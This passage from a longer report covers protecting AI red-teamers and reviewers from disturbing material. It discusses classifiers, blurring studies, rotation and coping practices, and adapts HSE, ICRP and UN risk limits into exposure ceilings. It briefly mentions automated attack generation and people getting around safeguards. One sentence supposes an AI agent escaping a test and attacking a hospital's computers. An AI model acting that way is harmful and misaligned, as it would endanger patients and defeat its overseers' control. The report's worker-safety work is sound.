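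Exploratory red teaming fits this rule badly. Nobody at Mindgard could have said in advance what decision the altered ChatGPT prompt would inform, because nobody expected it to produce gore. Applied strictly, the rule would cut the tests most likely to reveal unforeseen failures. It is better to approve a fixed block of time for exploration, and to ask again what decision further testing would inform when a tester finds something. By then the tester usually knows what the next prompt is likely to produce, and can judge whether seeing it would add anything.

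### Using software and harmless stand-ins

In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into categories) scores the answers for harm. The first model can use the scores to write better attacks. Developers can try thousands of prompts overnight this way without anyone reading the answers. When people write the prompts, a classifier can screen the answers so that the tester sees a score or a short label first.

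Automated tests can save a lot of time, but they may miss new kinds of failure. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that text-to-image models are especially vulnerable to prompts unlike those their developers prepared for. They think these models still need thorough human red teaming, particularly because offenders quickly find new ways around safeguards.

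Classifiers can also look more accurate than they are. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis of a toxic-comment classifier whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers accounted for how inconsistently people label the same comments. On this scale, 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guessing. Newer classifiers may do better, but an organisation should still have people check a random sample of the outputs its classifier passes. Most of that sample should be harmless, so the check adds little exposure.

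People also have to label the examples a classifier learns from. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) mentions that people labelling news articles for a language research project reported nightmares, although the task seemed fairly benign. A developer that buys a classifier has therefore moved some of the exposure to another firm's labellers. This can still reduce total exposure if the classifier screens outputs for years, but the developer should ask how the supplier treated its labellers.

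Automation is likely to leave human testers with worse material on average. Pendse and colleagues expect people to get the content that automated tools handle badly, which could be more consistently disturbing than what red-teamers see now. A tester can then see far fewer items but just as many severe ones, and the number of severe items could even rise if the company uses its faster tools to test many more prompts. An organisation that adopts automation should therefore track the severity of the remaining material as well as its volume.

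One worker interviewed in 2023 told Zhang and colleagues that "no amount of automation" could do the nuanced work that people do. AI models have improved so much since then that this is weak evidence about what they can do now. The same worker described a more lasting difficulty, reconciling the results when the same prompt classified the same terms differently each time. A person may have to read the disputed items, which are often the most ambiguous.

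Testers can also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar abilities. A cyber evaluator can ask an agent to retrieve a dummy file from a practice network, and a chemist can ask for the synthesis of a safe compound that is about as difficult to make as a toxic one. Testers must then infer how the model would handle the dangerous task, which it may fail or refuse even if it manages the safe one. For illegal images of children, Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop "image-free auditing", which would assess, without generating any images, what a model can produce. Examining the model's internal workings is one possible method, but they describe this use as unexplored, so organisations cannot yet rely on it.

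Software is best suited to repeating known attacks and counting failures. People are more useful in short periods of exploration, especially if the organisation uses software to run the hundreds of near-identical follow-up prompts they would otherwise have to run themselves.

### Putting a barrier between the tester and the output

If a tester has to examine an output, software can hide part of it until they need to see it. Researchers have tested several such tools, mostly on people doing moderation tasks, with mixed results.

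*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested filters for violent pictures on 107 people, mainly journalists and human rights investigators. Participants rated their negative feelings after viewing the filtered pictures and after viewing the originals. Full blurring reduced these feelings by 26%, but only seven participants could say what the blurred picture showed. A filter that turned a photograph into a black-and-white drawing reduced negative feelings by 30%, and 104 participants could describe the scene.

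Each filter had a different picture in that part of the study, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. When participants saw the same four images through every filter, they rated the drawings least disturbing, at 1.98 out of 5, compared with 3.00 for full blurring, but they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Many participants also said that their work would eventually require them to see the original. A filter would give them time to prepare and spare them repeated viewings, but it would not prevent the first viewing.

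Das and colleagues tested six versions of an image-review screen, some of which let viewers control the blurring. About 100 crowdworkers used each version, and every worker judged nine images. Accuracy fell as fixed blurring became stronger. Workers who could lift the blur with a slider, or reveal small areas by clicking or hovering, were about as accurate as those who saw the images unblurred. Those with the slider also reported more positive feelings than those who saw no blurring. The task took about 15 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of using such a tool every day.

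In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested two image filters on the live work of Google's own moderators, who reviewed unfiltered images for two weeks and filtered images for the next two. The 76 moderators who used greyscale reported more positive feelings afterwards and could still identify the most violent images. The 37 who used blurring reported fewer positive feelings and found it frustrating. Neither filter changed negative feelings, although a small effect could have gone undetected in groups of this size.

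Neither filter helped in two later simulations. In the first, psychologists randomly assigned 309 people in a mock moderation task to view images in their original form, blurred or in greyscale. The groups did not differ in mood, anxiety or intrusive memories afterwards. In the second, 365 people could choose how to view the images, and they chose blurring 14% of the time and greyscale 16%. The psychologists suggest that people may have imagined the missing details. If so, blurring might protect a red-teamer even less than a moderator, because someone who has just written a prompt for a mutilated body already has a picture of it in mind.

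Hiding parts of a text has not worked much better. Park and colleagues had 80 people in South Korea moderate 100 news comments, half of them hateful, in four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments. The others saw versions that hid the target of the abuse, softened the language, or did both and let the reader click to reveal the original. All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant difference between them, though groups this small could hide a modest benefit. Some participants thought that the tool kept them from absorbing hateful opinions. In the group that saw softened language, 75% agreed that it had protected their wellbeing despite the lack of a measured difference, so an employer cannot tell whether a viewing tool works by asking staff if they like it.

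The same experiment shows how these tools could distort a safety evaluation. Average accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, so hiding words had little effect on how well people identified hateful comments. But people who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe, at about 3.6 versus 3.9 for the originals. Red-teamers often have to report how bad an output is, so a tool that makes outputs seem milder could make the model look safer. Testers can sort outputs using the altered versions and open the original only when the final severity rating depends on it.

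Viewing tools are cheap, so employers should offer them, but they should not assume that blurring an image halves the risk. Testers can reasonably start with a short text description, followed if necessary by a small greyscale image that they can reveal in parts. Video should start muted, since moderators in research cited by Pendse and colleagues said that sound made it much more upsetting. The text description may be wrong, particularly if another model writes it, so testers must always be able to see the original.

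Other barriers prevent accidental exposure, including among people who have no part in the test. One office worker told Zhang et al. about the shock of seeing coworkers' screens when walking past. A separate room or a privacy screen would prevent that, and a separate machine for testing prevents testers from accidentally opening earlier outputs at home. Files should go into storage that only people working on the test can open, with previews turned off. These arrangements slow remote work and collaboration, so an organisation has most reason to use them for graphic, illegal or weapons-related material.

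### Changing how people do the work

Rotation spreads the same exposure across more people. Spence and DeMarco found that distress jumped with daily exposure, which is a reason to move testers from daily contact to one or two days a week. But if a single image can cause lasting harm, rotation exposes more people to that risk. Rotation may also weaken the evaluation, because red-teamers told Zhang and colleagues that their methods were intuitive and developed over time.

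Rotating staff is a poor way to limit exposure to dangerous knowledge, because testers keep that knowledge when they move to the next project and their replacements soon acquire it too. A safer approach for weapons work is to keep the team small and give each member only the information the task requires. However, those few people then bear more of the burden and have fewer colleagues to discuss it with.

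The organisation can also require two people to open the most hazardous files. This protects testers, because a blackmailer gains less by coercing someone who cannot open them alone. The second person should normally approve access without reading the file, because otherwise the rule doubles the number of people exposed.

Varied work may help too. Pendse and colleagues cite research that recommends giving each social worker different types of case to reduce emotional exhaustion. A red-team manager could, for example, alternate violent content with tests of factual accuracy, though the team would need enough mild work for everyone.

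Breaks give people time away from the material, but the evidence on how to fill them is inconsistent. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which videos of landscapes and baby animals reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. In another experiment, cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text. Employers should guarantee breaks and let staff decide how to use them.

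Paying by the item rewards people for rushing through harmful material and skipping breaks, so it is better to pay by time, as Anthropic did for its transcript reviewers in 2022. Paying by time won't achieve much if managers still count items. According to a press report cited by Das and colleagues, moderators found constant measurement of their accuracy as stressful as a quota. Managers can check the quality of testing by reviewing a sample of each tester's findings instead of scoring every item.

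### Helping the individual

Pendse and colleagues looked for protective practices in professions that resemble parts of red teaming. Like red teamers, actors adopt the viewpoint of people they would not want to be, therapists think about harm as part of their job, conflict photographers document it, and content moderators review it repeatedly.

| Practice | Profession | Possible use by red-teamers |
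|---|---|---|
| De-roling, which separates the performer from the part | Actors | Use a separate account and chat application for testing, and close both at the end of a session |
| Talking with others about how a role felt | Actors | Discuss the experience of an attack as well as the technique |
| Finding meaning in difficult work | Therapists | See the work as part of a wider effort to protect users |
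| Preparing for what one will see | Conflict photographers | Ask a colleague what the material is like, and imagine coping well with it |
| Rituals before and after viewing | Conflict photographers | Imagine putting on a raincoat, or a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen |
| A personal list of warning signs | Conflict photographers | Note changes in behaviour, emotions, beliefs and physical health that mean it is time to cut back |
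| Support from people who have done the job | Content moderators | Pay current or former moderators to act as peer supporters |

Pendse and colleagues tested none of these practices on red-teamers. De-roling seems the best match for testers who play abusers or extremists, and closing a separate account takes almost no effort. De-roling is less useful for testers who run prepared prompts without playing a part.

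The paper's suggestion that employers present red teaming as a way of "bearing witness" to harm needs more caution. People may cope better if they think their work matters, but an employer also benefits when staff regard unpleasant work as a calling and do not complain. The paper also suggests telling testers which safety features resulted from their findings, which gives them a reason for pride that they can check.

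"Debriefing" can also mean a treatment in which a counsellor leads someone through a detailed account of a traumatic event, usually in a single session soon afterwards. This treatment has done badly in trials. Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned burns patients to receive it or not. Thirteen months later, 26% of the treated patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The treated group had worse burns on average, which may explain some of the difference, but a later review of similar trials also found no benefit and recommended ending compulsory sessions. Actors' conversations about their roles are different, but managers still should not require testers to describe a horrific image in detail to prove they are coping.

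Resilience training, which teaches people to handle stress before it makes them ill, is popular with employers, but its benefits are also unclear. Wild and colleagues (2020) compared group resilience sessions with online information about mental health among more than 400 emergency workers in England and found that the group sessions were no more effective. Training might still help testers recognise symptoms early, but it does not justify giving them more exposure.

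The results for the computer game Tetris are more promising. Moving shapes around on a screen is thought to compete with forming visual memories for the same mental resources. Holmes and colleagues (2009) showed 40 people a distressing film, and thirty minutes later half of them played Tetris for ten minutes. The players had fewer flashbacks over the following week. Iyadurai and colleagues (2018) ran a trial with 71 people in a hospital emergency department after road accidents. Some briefly recalled the accident and then played Tetris, while the others filled in a log of their activities. The players had 62% fewer intrusive memories in the first week.

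Timing and the type of distraction both seem to matter. James and colleagues (2016) found that playing Tetris before a distressing film made no significant difference. In another experiment by Holmes's group, people who did a verbal quiz after the film had more flashbacks than people who did nothing. Each of these studies involved one film or one accident, but a tester may see new images every day. One participant in *AURA* was satisfied with Tetris or a walk after an occasional disturbing image, but thought the game might have to be compulsory for people who moderated all day. The evidence justifies offering Tetris after a bad session, but not requiring anyone to play.

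Confidentiality agreements can stop people from getting help. Pendse and colleagues note that these agreements usually cover a model's vulnerabilities but may not cover a tester's feelings. Worried employees will not want to rely on that uncertainty, so the agreement should state that staff can tell a doctor, therapist or peer supporter what kind of work they do and how it affects them. They can normally do this without naming the model or repeating a dangerous instruction. If the dangerous knowledge itself distresses them, the organisation may need a therapist who is permitted to hear more. Few therapists will have that permission, and staff may suspect that a therapist approved by the organisation is also working for it.

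### When protective measures fail

Many people do not trust their employer's counsellors. Moderators in studies reviewed by Pendse and colleagues feared that counsellors would report them to their employer, or that describing the content would traumatise the counsellor. Others wanted to leave work at work. Spence and colleagues found that talking to colleagues and having mental health services available were both associated with lower distress, but using the services was not. The people who used them may have been the most distressed to begin with, so this does not show that counselling fails. The findings suggest that employers should plan time with colleagues as carefully as a contract with a counselling firm.

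Some services exclude the people who need them or restrict what they can discuss. A participant in *AURA* said wellbeing sessions were not open to vendors' staff, and another felt therapy was a waste because the rules forbade talking about problems outside work. Pendse and colleagues mention a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. An independent provider that never gives names to managers would address some of the distrust, provided contractors can use it too and appointments count as paid work.

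People often don't use the protective software available to them. Of the 67 people surveyed by Zhang and colleagues, 24 never used an available option to turn off video, and 19 never used one to turn off audio. Some may have had good reasons, such as one participant who viewed images unfiltered to understand their context. Others may have found that the tools slowed them down when managers were measuring their output. If most staff switch off the blur, their employer should look at their workload before telling them to switch it back on.

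Moderation API, a company that sells moderation software, keeps its blur settings out of the review queue so that reviewers are not tempted to weaken their protection during a shift. They can still hover over an image to see the original briefly. This is a sensible compromise, because reviewers control what they see of each image without being able to remove the blur for the rest of the day in a moment of impatience. But the software applies no protection if neither the reviewer nor the employer chooses any settings, so an organisation could buy it and tell staff that blurring is available while leaving every image unblurred.

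New work can offset even a successful measure. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that the team allowed only a certain number of sessions a week and was "always overbooked". If software halves the time a test takes, a team like that will be under pressure to run twice as many, and its members may see as much harmful material as before.

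## Setting the limits

Some exposure remains after screening, blurring and rotation, and the organisation has to decide how much of it managers may ask anyone to accept. Nobody has found a safe dose of disturbing material, so there is no established limit to adopt. Safety regulators, radiation scientists and the United Nations have all set limits for work that is never completely safe, and parts of their methods suit AI testing.

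### Bands of tolerable risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom band is "broadly acceptable", about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the employer assesses it properly, reduces it as low as reasonably practicable, and keeps checking that this is still so. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it for some benefit, even if not everyone agrees to take it.

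The scheme began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said the evaluation should be based on public opinion. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and extended the bands to other workplaces in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

The top band begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who must bear a risk for society's benefit. The boundary of the bottom band is one in a million for both groups. HSE offers these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. If an AI developer ran laboratory trials at the 1 in 1,000 limit, the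 trials would be about 13 times as deadly as farming was then.

In practice, the ALARP rule gives workers most of their protection. The key case, according to HSE, is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned the roof and sides of an underground road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

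HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major chemical accident could happen, explains what an operator must do in each risk band. In the top band, it must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, it must make a specific case that it has done enough, and the case must be fuller when the risk is higher. In the bottom band, it may be able to rely on established good practice, if that practice is up to date and relevant. Few employers of red-teamers could do this, because the field has little established practice.

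HSE's numbers are hard to apply to AI testing because they cover only deaths. A manager cannot convert a tester's nightmares into a fraction of a death, and HSE says no agreed weights exist even for comparing one death with another, such as a child's with an elderly person's. The numbers could in principle apply to laboratory work, but a small employer could never show from its own records that it met them. By the rule of three, a team would need about 3,000 person-years without a death to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, which would take a team of twelve 250 years.

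HSE's approach to hazardous chemicals is more useful. In 2001 Britain had two kinds of limit for chemicals in workplace air, which it replaced with a single kind in 2005. If scientists could identify an exposure level with minimal risk, and good practice could achieve it, regulators set the limit at that level. For chemicals with serious effects and no identifiable safe level, regulators set a maximum at the level that was reasonably practicable in the activity where exposure was hardest to control, and employers had to keep exposure as far below it as they reasonably could. A limit on violent images has to work like that maximum. It is the most exposure that a well-run team should need on its most difficult project, and a tester who stays below it may still be harmed.

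HSE still relies on the bands and says their principles have not changed, but it also says they are not guidance for employers. Many companies borrow them anyway, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, and, as their title indicates, they are critical of the results. An AI developer can borrow the structure too, but it cannot expect an inspector to accept a risk just because the developer has placed it in the middle band. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its separate advice to inspectors on ALARP.

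### Ordinary limits and emergencies

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie radiation rules in most countries, treats limits as one of three protections. Before anyone adds a source of radiation, they must have reason to think it will do more good than harm. They must then keep the doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Finally, no individual's total dose may exceed a fixed limit.

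The individual restrictions exist for fairness. The arrangement with the lowest total dose might put most of it on two or three people, and ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* includes a recommendation to restrict individual doses to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes". An AI team could have the same problem if its fastest reviewer took all the worst material.

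ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the limit for workers as 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose adjusted for harm) a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. ICRP estimates the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at around 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv) and assumes it rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses. On that estimate, a year at 20 mSv adds about 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, to a worker's risk of serious harm in later life.

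Radiation scientists also weight exposure by severity. They multiply the energy each tissue absorbs by one number for the type of radiation and another for the tissue's sensitivity, then add up the results. ICRP calculates the total for a hypothetical "Reference Person", using rounded averages for both sexes and all ages. It recommends using the total to plan work and check compliance with limits, but not to work out afterwards what a dose did to a particular person. An organisation that weights disturbing content should apply the same restriction. If a tester becomes ill after a month within the limit, the total is no evidence that the work was harmless.

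Dose limits apply only to planned work. For emergencies, ICRP uses reference levels, which are planning values for the dose that remains after protective measures. ICRP recommends setting them between 20 and 100 mSv, either from a single exposure or over a year. The ordinary limits do not apply to informed volunteers who are saving lives or trying to prevent a catastrophe.

Guidance for emergency workers usually permits higher radiation doses when more is at stake. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Emergency worker turn-back dose guidance* allows 50 mSv for averting a large collective dose, 500 mSv for preventing severe injuries and 1,000 mSv for saving lives. Workers may not exceed these doses unless the incident commander approves. The agency has since revised the standard behind these figures, so they serve better as an example than as current advice. The American figures in RadResponder's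 *Worker Safety* rise from 100 mSv for protecting property that the public needs to 250 mSv for saving lives and 500 mSv for saving lives in a catastrophe.

The distinction between planned work and emergencies applies well to AI testing. ICRP describes an emergency as an unexpected situation that requires urgent attention. A product launch planned for months is not unexpected, even if testing is far behind schedule. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a hospital's computers, staff might have to read dangerous or disturbing logs quickly to stop it. A reference level could then allow informed volunteers to exceed the ordinary limit for a few days.

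ICRP's distinction between a person's total dose and the dose from one source is also worth copying. The dose limit covers all regulated sources together, while a lower "dose constraint" applies to each source. Without a similar rule, two project managers could each keep the same tester within the limit, and the tester could still do twice as much work as anyone intended. This could easily happen, since more than a third of the workers in the *AURA* survey did more than one type of content work.

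Averaging a limit over several years, as is done for radiation, works poorly for disturbing material. The ICRP can allow 50 mSv in one year and less in the next because it assumes that harm is proportional to the total dose. No study of moderators or red-teamers shows that ten hours of torture images this week and none next week do the same harm as five hours in each week. Unused allowance under a weekly limit on disturbing material should therefore not carry over to later weeks.

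### Matching the risk to the task

The United Nations sends staff to places where they may be shot at or kidnapped, and a single limit on risk for everybody would stop some of its most important work. The UN Chief Executives Board's policy, *United Nations System Programme Criticality Framework* (2016), links the risk that staff are allowed to face to the importance of their work.

UN staff in a country first list their planned activities, grouped into "outputs" such as a vaccination programme. They score each output from 0 to 5 for its contribution to each of up to six goals, then multiply the average by a 1-to-5 score for how likely staff are to be able to carry it out. The result places the output in PC4 (the least critical), PC3 or PC2. The top category, PC1, has a separate test. The activity must save lives on a large scale with an immediate and significant effect on mortality, or the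 Secretary-General must have directed or endorsed it for that particular situation.

A separate security process rates the danger as low, medium, high or very high. Staff may do any work where the risk is low, everything except PC4 where it is medium, only PC1 and PC2 where it is high, and only PC1 where it is very high. "Very high" means that injury or death remains likely even after all security measures. For work at that level, the head of the UN agency involved must certify that the activity is PC1 and can go ahead at very high risk, and the UN's most senior security official must then give final approval.

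The UN rates the importance of work separately from its danger, and the people making each rating must not consider the other. This rule would suit an AI developer, since a manager who believes a test is vital has a reason to see its risks as small. The project leader could write down why the test matters, while health and security staff rate the exposure without reading the explanation. When the UN rates risk, it also counts only the security measures already in place. By that standard, a developer would not count a promised blurring tool until it worked.

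Importance is easier to exaggerate in AI testing than in humanitarian aid. Almost any evaluation might protect millions of people from a dangerous model, and if that possibility were enough to raise the limit, the limit would soon restrict very little. The UN's requirement of an immediate effect on mortality would exclude most evaluations. Developers can also usually delay a model's release until more people are available to test it, whereas delaying food or vaccines can kill people within weeks. Giving a chief executive the Secretary-General's power to endorse an activity would be risky, because they might use it to meet a launch date.

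An AI organisation should therefore set its ordinary limits without regard to how important the work is, and consider importance only when deciding whether exceptional work qualifies for a reference level. It should not copy the UN's top level of risk, because it is hard to think of an evaluation that would justify likely death or serious injury to the person carrying it out.

The UN policy covers individual contractors, but not staff who are both locally recruited and paid by the hour. It also excludes work that other organisations do without UN personnel present. An AI developer that copied those definitions could leave out many of its crowdworkers and outsourced labellers.

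### What an organisation can count

Hours are the easiest to limit because software can record them, but an hour of racist jokes and an hour of realistic torture images are recorded the same way. If a new tool lets a tester view images twice as fast, exposure per recorded hour doubles.

Counting only items can understate exposure, because a tester who spends forty minutes talking to a model that is playing an abused child may record only one item. It is better to limit both hours and items. The number of days a week on which someone sees graphic material should also be limited, because Spence and DeMarco found that distress among moderators rose sharply with daily exposure. A weekly limit on hours alone would not prevent daily exposure, since five hours a week can mean an hour every working day.

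An organisation can account for severity by giving worse material more weight, for example by counting each minute of it as two. No study has shown that two is more accurate than three or five. Adding up weighted hours also assumes that enough mild material does as much harm as a little terrible material, which may be false. A separate limit on severe items partly solves this problem, because it prevents a manager from filling someone's whole allowance with the worst images.

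Testers can make the weights more consistent by independently rating the same sample, using written examples for each level. They will probably still disagree, and experienced testers may rate an item lower because they have grown used to similar ones. The organisation should use the higher rating when testers disagree, and let anyone raise the rating of an item that affected them badly. It should also state that the weights are a convention, so that nobody mistakes "25 weighted hours" for a measurement.

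Symptoms are closer to what the employer wants to prevent, but they appear too late to serve as a limit. Zagi Kozarov, the Australian solicitor, had worked on abuse cases for more than two years before she became dizzy at work, and she was diagnosed six months later. An employer that waits for nightmares before reducing someone's exposure acts only after the person has been harmed. Symptoms are still a good reason to stop work.

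### Risks that an hourly budget cannot control

A limit on hours of exposure makes sense if more exposure brings more harm and a small amount is usually bearable. Neither condition holds for a serious crime, an outbreak or a kidnapping. If the law forbids making an image, a limit of one a month would authorise a crime every month. An expert who has learned how to build a weapon will still know how after time away from the work.

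HSE has banned some work because the risk was so high and so hard to control that it had no confidence in any protective measure. One example is the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily. Britain also bars people under 18 from certain work with lead, partly because the public objected to young people doing it even with precautions.

An AI organisation should have a short list of similar prohibitions. Testers should never deliberately make illegal images of children unless a lawyer has confirmed that the law allows those testers to do so. Novices should never handle organisms that could cause an outbreak. The organisation should also set a minimum age for work with graphic or dangerous outputs, since the organisers of the DEFCON exercise let children take part in red teaming.

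Some work is useful enough to allow but too dangerous to approve by the hour, such as using a model without its safeguards, reading detailed weapons information, or running agents on a network that might have a route to the internet. A named person should approve each task separately, including the staff involved, the purpose, the safeguards and an end date. The UN has one official certify the importance of the work and another approve the risk. This is a good example to follow because neither official can authorize the work alone.

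A short task still needs the full safeguards. HSE gives the example of a machine guard, which must be in place however briefly someone uses the machine. It also says that an employer cannot justify going without protective measures by periodically dismissing and replacing workers to keep each person's exposure short. Similarly, an agent needs a properly isolated network even for a ten-minute test, and assigning a different engineer each day does not make a poorly isolated network safer.

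Approvals can become a formality, particularly if one director has to read thirty requests a week. The approver needs enough time and technical knowledge to refuse a request, and should not have a bonus that depends on the launch.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how often a model gives realistic help with planning violent attacks. The test lasts four weeks and produces 3,000 outputs a week. A reviewer needs two minutes for each, so reading them all would take 100 hours a week. Screening software removes 80% of them, which leaves 600 outputs, or 20 hours of reading a week.

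A quarter of the remaining outputs are severe, and the developer counts time spent on those double. The 5 hours spent on severe outputs therefore count as 10, and the other 15 hours count once, for a total of 25 weighted hours. If nobody may do more than 5 weighted hours a week, the developer needs five reviewers. Each will spend about 4 actual hours a week on the material, ideally split over two days.

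The number of reviewers depends heavily on the weight, as this table shows.

| Assumption about the 600 outputs | Weighted hours a week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A quarter are severe, and severe time counts once | 20 | 4 |
| A quarter are severe, and severe time counts double | 25 | 5 |
| A quarter are severe, and severe time counts triple | 30 | 6 |
| All are severe, and severe time counts double | 40 | 8 |

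The case in the last row could happen if the software became good enough to deal with all the milder outputs, and the developer ran more tests until people again had 600 outputs to read. The logged time would still be 20 hours a week, but the developer would need eight reviewers instead of five. A manager who looked only at hours would see no reason to hire the other three.

If two of the five original reviewers decline, the other three can do 15 weighted hours a week between them. The test requires 100 weighted hours, so it will take about 6.7 weeks instead of four. To finish on time without reading less, each reviewer would have to do more than 8 weighted hours a week, which the limit is meant to prevent.

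The developer could also keep to four weeks and have the reviewers read a random 60% of the outputs. The margin of error for a percentage shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would be 1/√0.6, or about 1.29, times as wide. If 10% of the outputs reviewed were dangerous, the margin would grow from about 1.2 percentage points to 1.5. Many release decisions would be the same with either margin.

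The loss is worse when the developer is looking for a very rare failure. If reviewers found no failures in 2,400 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.125%, by the rule of three. If they found none in 1,440, it could be as high as 0.21%, about two-thirds higher. A developer worried about one catastrophic answer in a thousand should therefore take the extra weeks or find more reviewers.

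Even with five willing reviewers who are all within the limit, the developer may have to reduce their exposure further. Suppose an engineer could spend two days improving the software so that it removed another 100 harmless outputs a week, saving more than 13 hours of reading over the test. Two days of an engineer's time is unlikely to be grossly out of proportion to that benefit, so the ALARP rule would still require the improvement. The original plan also puts all five people at the limit every week. If one fell ill, the developer would have to delay the test or shrink the sample, so it should plan for that before it promises a release date.

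### Fixed ceilings and personal judgement

A fixed ceiling on exposure treats everyone the same, although people react very differently. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, some of the moderators with daily exposure were coping well and might have managed more, while others may have needed much less. Letting people monitor themselves, as Ganguli and colleagues did with Anthropic's crowdworkers, also gives them more control over their work.

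However, staff who monitor themselves rely on their own judgement, which desensitisation may impair. Kozarov was already ill when she called herself passionate about her work. A contractor paid by the hour also loses money by stopping, and a new employee may not want to be the first on the team to admit needing a break.

HSE and ICRP both set limits for an imaginary person rather than for each worker. HSE explains that assessing everybody separately would take too many resources and make it hard to draw general conclusions. It sees individual assessment mainly as a way to check whether a general measure suits a particular person. Radiation rules include some adjustments for individuals. After a worker declares that she is pregnant, her employer should keep the additional dose to the embryo or fetus to about 1 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy.

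Testing organisations can combine the two approaches by letting people set a personal limit, but only below the ceiling. A tester who has just had or lost a child could ask the health staff for a lower limit, and the health staff would tell the project manager only the new number. People should not have to give a reason for every change, or those who most need a lower limit may not ask.

Under a general ceiling, an experienced tester who could safely do eight hours will have to stop at five, even though they may know better than anybody else how to find the next flaw. If long-term studies showed how to identify people who tolerate more, there would be a case for individual limits above the ceiling. At present, an employer can usually make up for a ceiling that is too low by hiring more reviewers or delaying the test, but it may not find out that a ceiling is too high until someone is ill.

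### Who sets the limit and who may exceed it

Managers know what a test requires and how much delay would cost, but they have the strongest reason to want a high limit. Occupational health staff know more about stress and trauma, but they cannot calculate a safe limit because research has not established one. Workers' representatives know what happens when a deadline approaches and speak for the people who will bear the risk, but they may accept more exposure in return for higher pay, or represent employees and overlook contractors.

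None of these groups should set the limit alone, because the choice depends partly on values. HSE says the boundaries between its own bands result from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect what the people concerned value as well as what is practicable. HSE also says its inspectors check whether employers adequately involve and consult workers on health and safety.

In a reasonable procedure, managers first estimate how much exposure the work will still require with all protective measures in place. Health staff then propose a ceiling without seeing the launch date, and workers' representatives, including someone chosen by contractors, agree to it or ask for a lower one. A senior executive outside the project signs the result and is answerable for it. The executive should not be able to set a higher ceiling than the health staff recommend, since that would let the executive ignore their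 advice whenever it was inconvenient. A five-person firm may have no health department or union, but it can pay an outside specialist for a day and let the testers choose a colleague to speak for them.

Nobody should be able to exceed an ordinary limit for planned work. If a test needs more hours than managers expected, they can add people, reduce the sample or wait. They can propose a different limit for future work, but not during the project that would benefit from it.

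Work above the ordinary limit should require an unexpected event, a serious danger to other people that the work could reduce, and informed volunteers. The organisation should choose the reference level in advance. In the invented example, it might be 10 weighted hours in one week, followed by two weeks without severe material. Emergencies leave little time for committees, so the IAEA guidance lets the incident commander approve higher doses. A testing organisation can keep a senior person on call to approve exposure above the limit, as long as that person does not run the project and a health specialist also agrees.

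The prohibitions need to be even stricter, because no executive can waive a criminal law and an emergency does not make a novice competent to handle a dangerous organism.

Some people will exceed a limit by accident, for instance when a conversation is far more severe than its label. When a dose in radiation work exceeds a constraint or reference level, ICRP recommends investigating the reasons, but does not think the breach should automatically lead to regulatory action. A testing organisation should treat honest overruns similarly. If it punishes testers for reporting them, some will stop the clock and keep reading, and the log will wrongly show that everyone stayed within the limit.

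## Telling staff, obtaining agreement and allowing refusal

Once an organisation has set its limits, it can tell people what a role involves and ask whether they will do it. Raina Singh was not given that choice. At 24 she took a data-labelling job, with an unclear description, at a contractor to a global technology platform. For six months she mostly checked short messages for scams. The contractor then moved her, without notice, to a project where she had to flag and remove child sexual abuse content. When she complained, her manager replied, "This is God's work – you're keeping children safe," according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*, which retold a Guardian report in February 2026.

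Singh had agreed to a different job. To prevent such a mismatch, an employer has to tell people what the work involves in the advertisement, at the interview, in the contract, before each project, and whenever the material changes.

### The advertisement, the interview and the contract

A job advertisement should name the kind of material ("realistic AI-generated images of violence"), its format, and roughly how much of the week it takes up. It should also mention whether the person will write harmful prompts or only review results, and whether secrecy will restrict what they can publish. Many employers disclose far less. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* reported that recruiters in India promote labelling jobs as "easy" and needing little skill. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that the job description for a vacancy on their own team was "absurdly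 vague".

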